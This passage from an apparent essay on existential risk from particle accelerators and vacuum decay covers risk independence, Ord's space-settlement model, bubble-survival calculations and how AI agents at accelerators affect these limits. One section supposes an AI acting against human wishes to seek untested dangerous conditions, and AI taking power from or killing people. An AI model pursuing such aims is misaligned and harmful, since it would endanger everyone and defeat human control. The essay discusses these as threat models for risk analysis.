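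Multiplying in this way is correct only if the chances are independent from one programme to the next. A one in a billion chance of disaster from a single programme could mean that accidents are possible but rare, and each programme has its own independent one in a billion chance. With 10^11 programmes, we should then expect 100 disasters. Or it could mean that the laws of physics almost certainly make the experiment harmless, with a one in a billion chance that they make it fatal every time. In that case, the probability of a disaster somewhere is still one in a billion, however many programmes there are.

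Comparing an experiment directly with nature can give a much lower limit on its risk than 10^−12. If our survival is evidence, even 10^11 copies of RHIC would have at most a 6 × 10^−25 chance of triggering vacuum decay over their lifetimes. But a machine that made 10^17 collisions at 10^11 GeV would produce a trillion times as many as Hut and Rees's count of natural ones, so on their estimate the natural record would set no limit on its risk. Strumia's higher estimate for collisions around magnetars could restore a limit for one such machine, but not for an unlimited number of them.

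The philosopher Toby Ord, who also worked on the flawed-argument calculation, applied this reasoning to space settlement in a comment on JordanStone's online essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). Settling other planets protects a civilization from local disasters, but each new settlement is another place where someone could start an accident that spreads. Ord wrote that with 100 billion settled systems, the galaxy would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of that risk every century.

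Ord's simple model gives each planet a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so civilization ends only if all the planets destroy themselves in the same century or one planet destroys them all.

| Settled planets | Approximate risk to the whole civilization per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
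| 6 | 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

The safest number here is six. That figure depends on arbitrary inputs, but for a wide range of inputs the risk falls and then rises as the number increases.

Keeping the risk to a galaxy of 100 billion systems at 1% per century would require each system to pose a risk of about 10^−13. Ord thinks it unclear whether that is achievable, though he adds that only the actual chance has to be so low, and nobody needs to be that confident about the physics. He also suggests that the risk depends on the number of independently governed systems rather than the number of people, since a well-run system can restrain its most reckless citizens. Most settlements could also do without dangerous technology, for example if their inhabitants lived in virtual worlds and could not affect anything outside them.

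### Settlers and bubbles

An appendix to *Destroying the universe* models what would happen if settlers spread between galaxies and some of them triggered vacuum decay. Because space is expanding, light leaving today can never travel beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, and neither can settlers or bubbles of decayed vacuum. Let N be the expected number of settled galaxies inside the horizon that trigger a decay.

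In the simplest version, settlers travel at the speed of light, and any galaxy that is going to trigger a decay does so as soon as they arrive. A galaxy is lost if a bubble can reach it before the expansion of space puts it out of range. Let r be a galaxy's distance from our own as a fraction of the distance to the horizon. The places from which a bubble could reach it form an ellipsoid that fills (1 − r²)/8 of the volume inside the horizon. The galaxy therefore survives with probability

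e^(−N(1 − r²)/8).

Close to the horizon, r is nearly 1 and survival is almost certain, because a bubble that starts behind the settlers never catches up. Averaging the formula over all the galaxies gives the fraction that survives.

| Expected decays inside the horizon | Fraction of settled galaxies that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% |

For large N, the surviving fraction is close to 12/N. If settlers reached a billion galaxies and triggered a decay in one of every ten million, N would be 100 and about a ninth of the galaxies would survive, nearly all of them at the frontier.

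Real settlers would travel more slowly than light, but they would also need time to build whatever triggers the decay. Whether anyone escapes depends on which effect is larger. If the settlers are fast enough, a bubble starts too late to overtake the frontier before the expansion of space separates the two, and the outermost galaxies survive as before. If the settlers are too slow, every galaxy they have reached lies within range of some possible bubble, and the fraction that survives falls exponentially as N grows.

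The speed that separates the two cases is e^(−T/17) times the speed of light, where T is the delay in billions of years. The 17 is there because distances will eventually grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 17 billion years. After a delay of a million years, the settlers would have to average more than 99.994% of the speed of light, including stops, but after a billion years 94% would be enough.

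*Destroying the universe* concludes that if anyone can trigger vacuum decay, it would be unwise to let every group settle space without restrictions. We cannot infer how large N would be from our past survival, because it limits only the accidents that earlier civilizations might have caused.

### What AI changes

AI agents already plan and run experiments at accelerators. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Advanced Light Source, a facility in California that uses fast electrons to make X-rays. Given a request in ordinary language, the system makes a plan, looks up past data, writes the control scripts, operates the machine and analyses the results. In one typical task it cut preparation time about a hundredfold, even compared with an expert, and stayed within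 the safety limits that apply to human operators.

*Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that agents went from first demonstrations to working systems in nuclear and particle physics during 2025 and 2026. For example, they now prepare, run and process simulations of reactors and radiation shielding. The review predicts that AI will work with people in laboratories rather than replace them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Moreno and colleagues titled *AI agents can already autonomously perform experimental high energy physics*.

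An AI agent that runs an existing accelerator within its normal settings does not change the physics of the collisions, so the same limits apply as with human operators. More advanced AI could matter in other ways.

An advanced AI could design conditions that nature has never produced. As *Destroying the universe* notes, cosmic rays put no limit on the risk from carefully arranged collisions of many particles, or from two-particle collisions at the far higher energies that might create tiny black holes. A system that is good at finding unusual arrangements is more likely than a human team to create conditions outside the range found in nature. If it does, neither Earth's age nor its formation date limits the risk.

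AI could also multiply the number of experiments. If an experiment has a natural counterpart, the limit still holds but rises in proportion to the number of trials. A hundred times as many LHC programmes would raise the limit based on impacts on Earth from one in 50,000 to one in 500. To have this effect, AI would have to help build more machines, or more powerful ones. Preparing experiments a hundred times faster would not be enough by itself, since the number of collisions depends on the machine's beams and operating hours.

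If AI speeds up expansion into space, the number of independent programmes could grow much sooner. Faster travel would also help settlers outrun any bubbles. Limits derived from natural catastrophes do not constrain how many of these programmes would make a dangerous choice. Our survival is evidence only about accidents that other civilizations, perhaps with their own AI, could already have caused.

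An AI might also act against human wishes and try to cause a disaster. Its intentions would not affect the safety of an experiment with a natural counterpart, because a proton collision is equally harmless whoever arranges it. But a system trying to do damage would have good reason to seek conditions that cosmic rays have not already produced. JordanStone is most concerned about a superintelligence that does not care about its own survival, such as one built to end suffering on a vast scale. There is no known defence against vacuum decay, so such a system would need to succeed only once. Earth's history provides no evidence of how likely anyone is to build one.

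Loss of control over AI is a separate danger from a physics accident, though it could lead to one. An AI could take power from people or kill them with weapons and machines that involve no new physics. We can't estimate that risk from cosmic-ray collisions or Earth's late formation. An AI that spread through space and left no room for new observers would count as a spreading accident, but our survival would limit only how often that had already happened elsewhere. If the AI stayed on its own planet, its takeover would be a local accident.

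*Space settlement and the time of perils* discusses a claim from Ord's book *The Precipice* that unaligned AI and vacuum collapse would each probably affect every settled planet if it affected one. The paper accepts that this may be true of vacuum collapse but questions it for AI, because people on another planet could refuse to run a harmful AI sent to them, whereas they would have no way to refuse an expanding vacuum bubble.

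### Reasons to expect less danger

The energies required may be beyond any civilization's reach. According to *Destroying the universe*, triggering vacuum decay is very unlikely with the resources of Earth or even the Solar System, and more likely than not impossible for a civilization that controls a galaxy. Electric fields close to the strongest that physics allows would shorten the accelerators needed to make tiny black holes, but it is unclear whether anyone could produce such fields. The Higgs wave is especially unlikely to arise by accident because it requires such precision.

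More intelligence would not necessarily remove these obstacles. In the discussion of JordanStone's essay, Lukas Finnveden gives the example of a 10^100-kilogram black hole. Physicists can calculate how it would behave, but nobody could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter. A state that triggers vacuum decay might also be physically impossible to create.

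Capable AI might also find the danger before anyone could cause it. Finnveden expects interstellar settlement to be slow enough that very capable AI will come first and have plenty of time to work out what is safe, provided people have learned to make it do what they intend. Another commenter suggests sending AI monitors with every group of settlers to enforce the law. The monitors would have to know which experiments to forbid, and it may be possible to work out some of this from theory, such as whether tiny black holes trigger decay.

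AI could also check existing safety arguments, which would reduce the chance of an undetected flaw. The reduction would be smaller than it seemed if one system wrote the argument and a close copy checked it, since both might make the same mistake.

Anyone who wanted to use a practical trigger could also learn how from the calculation that identified it. This would matter more if the trigger fitted inside a laboratory, because others would have no warning. They would have time to notice and intervene if it required an accelerator as long as the radius of the Milky Way, which would take tens of thousands of years to build even if the builders travelled at light speed.
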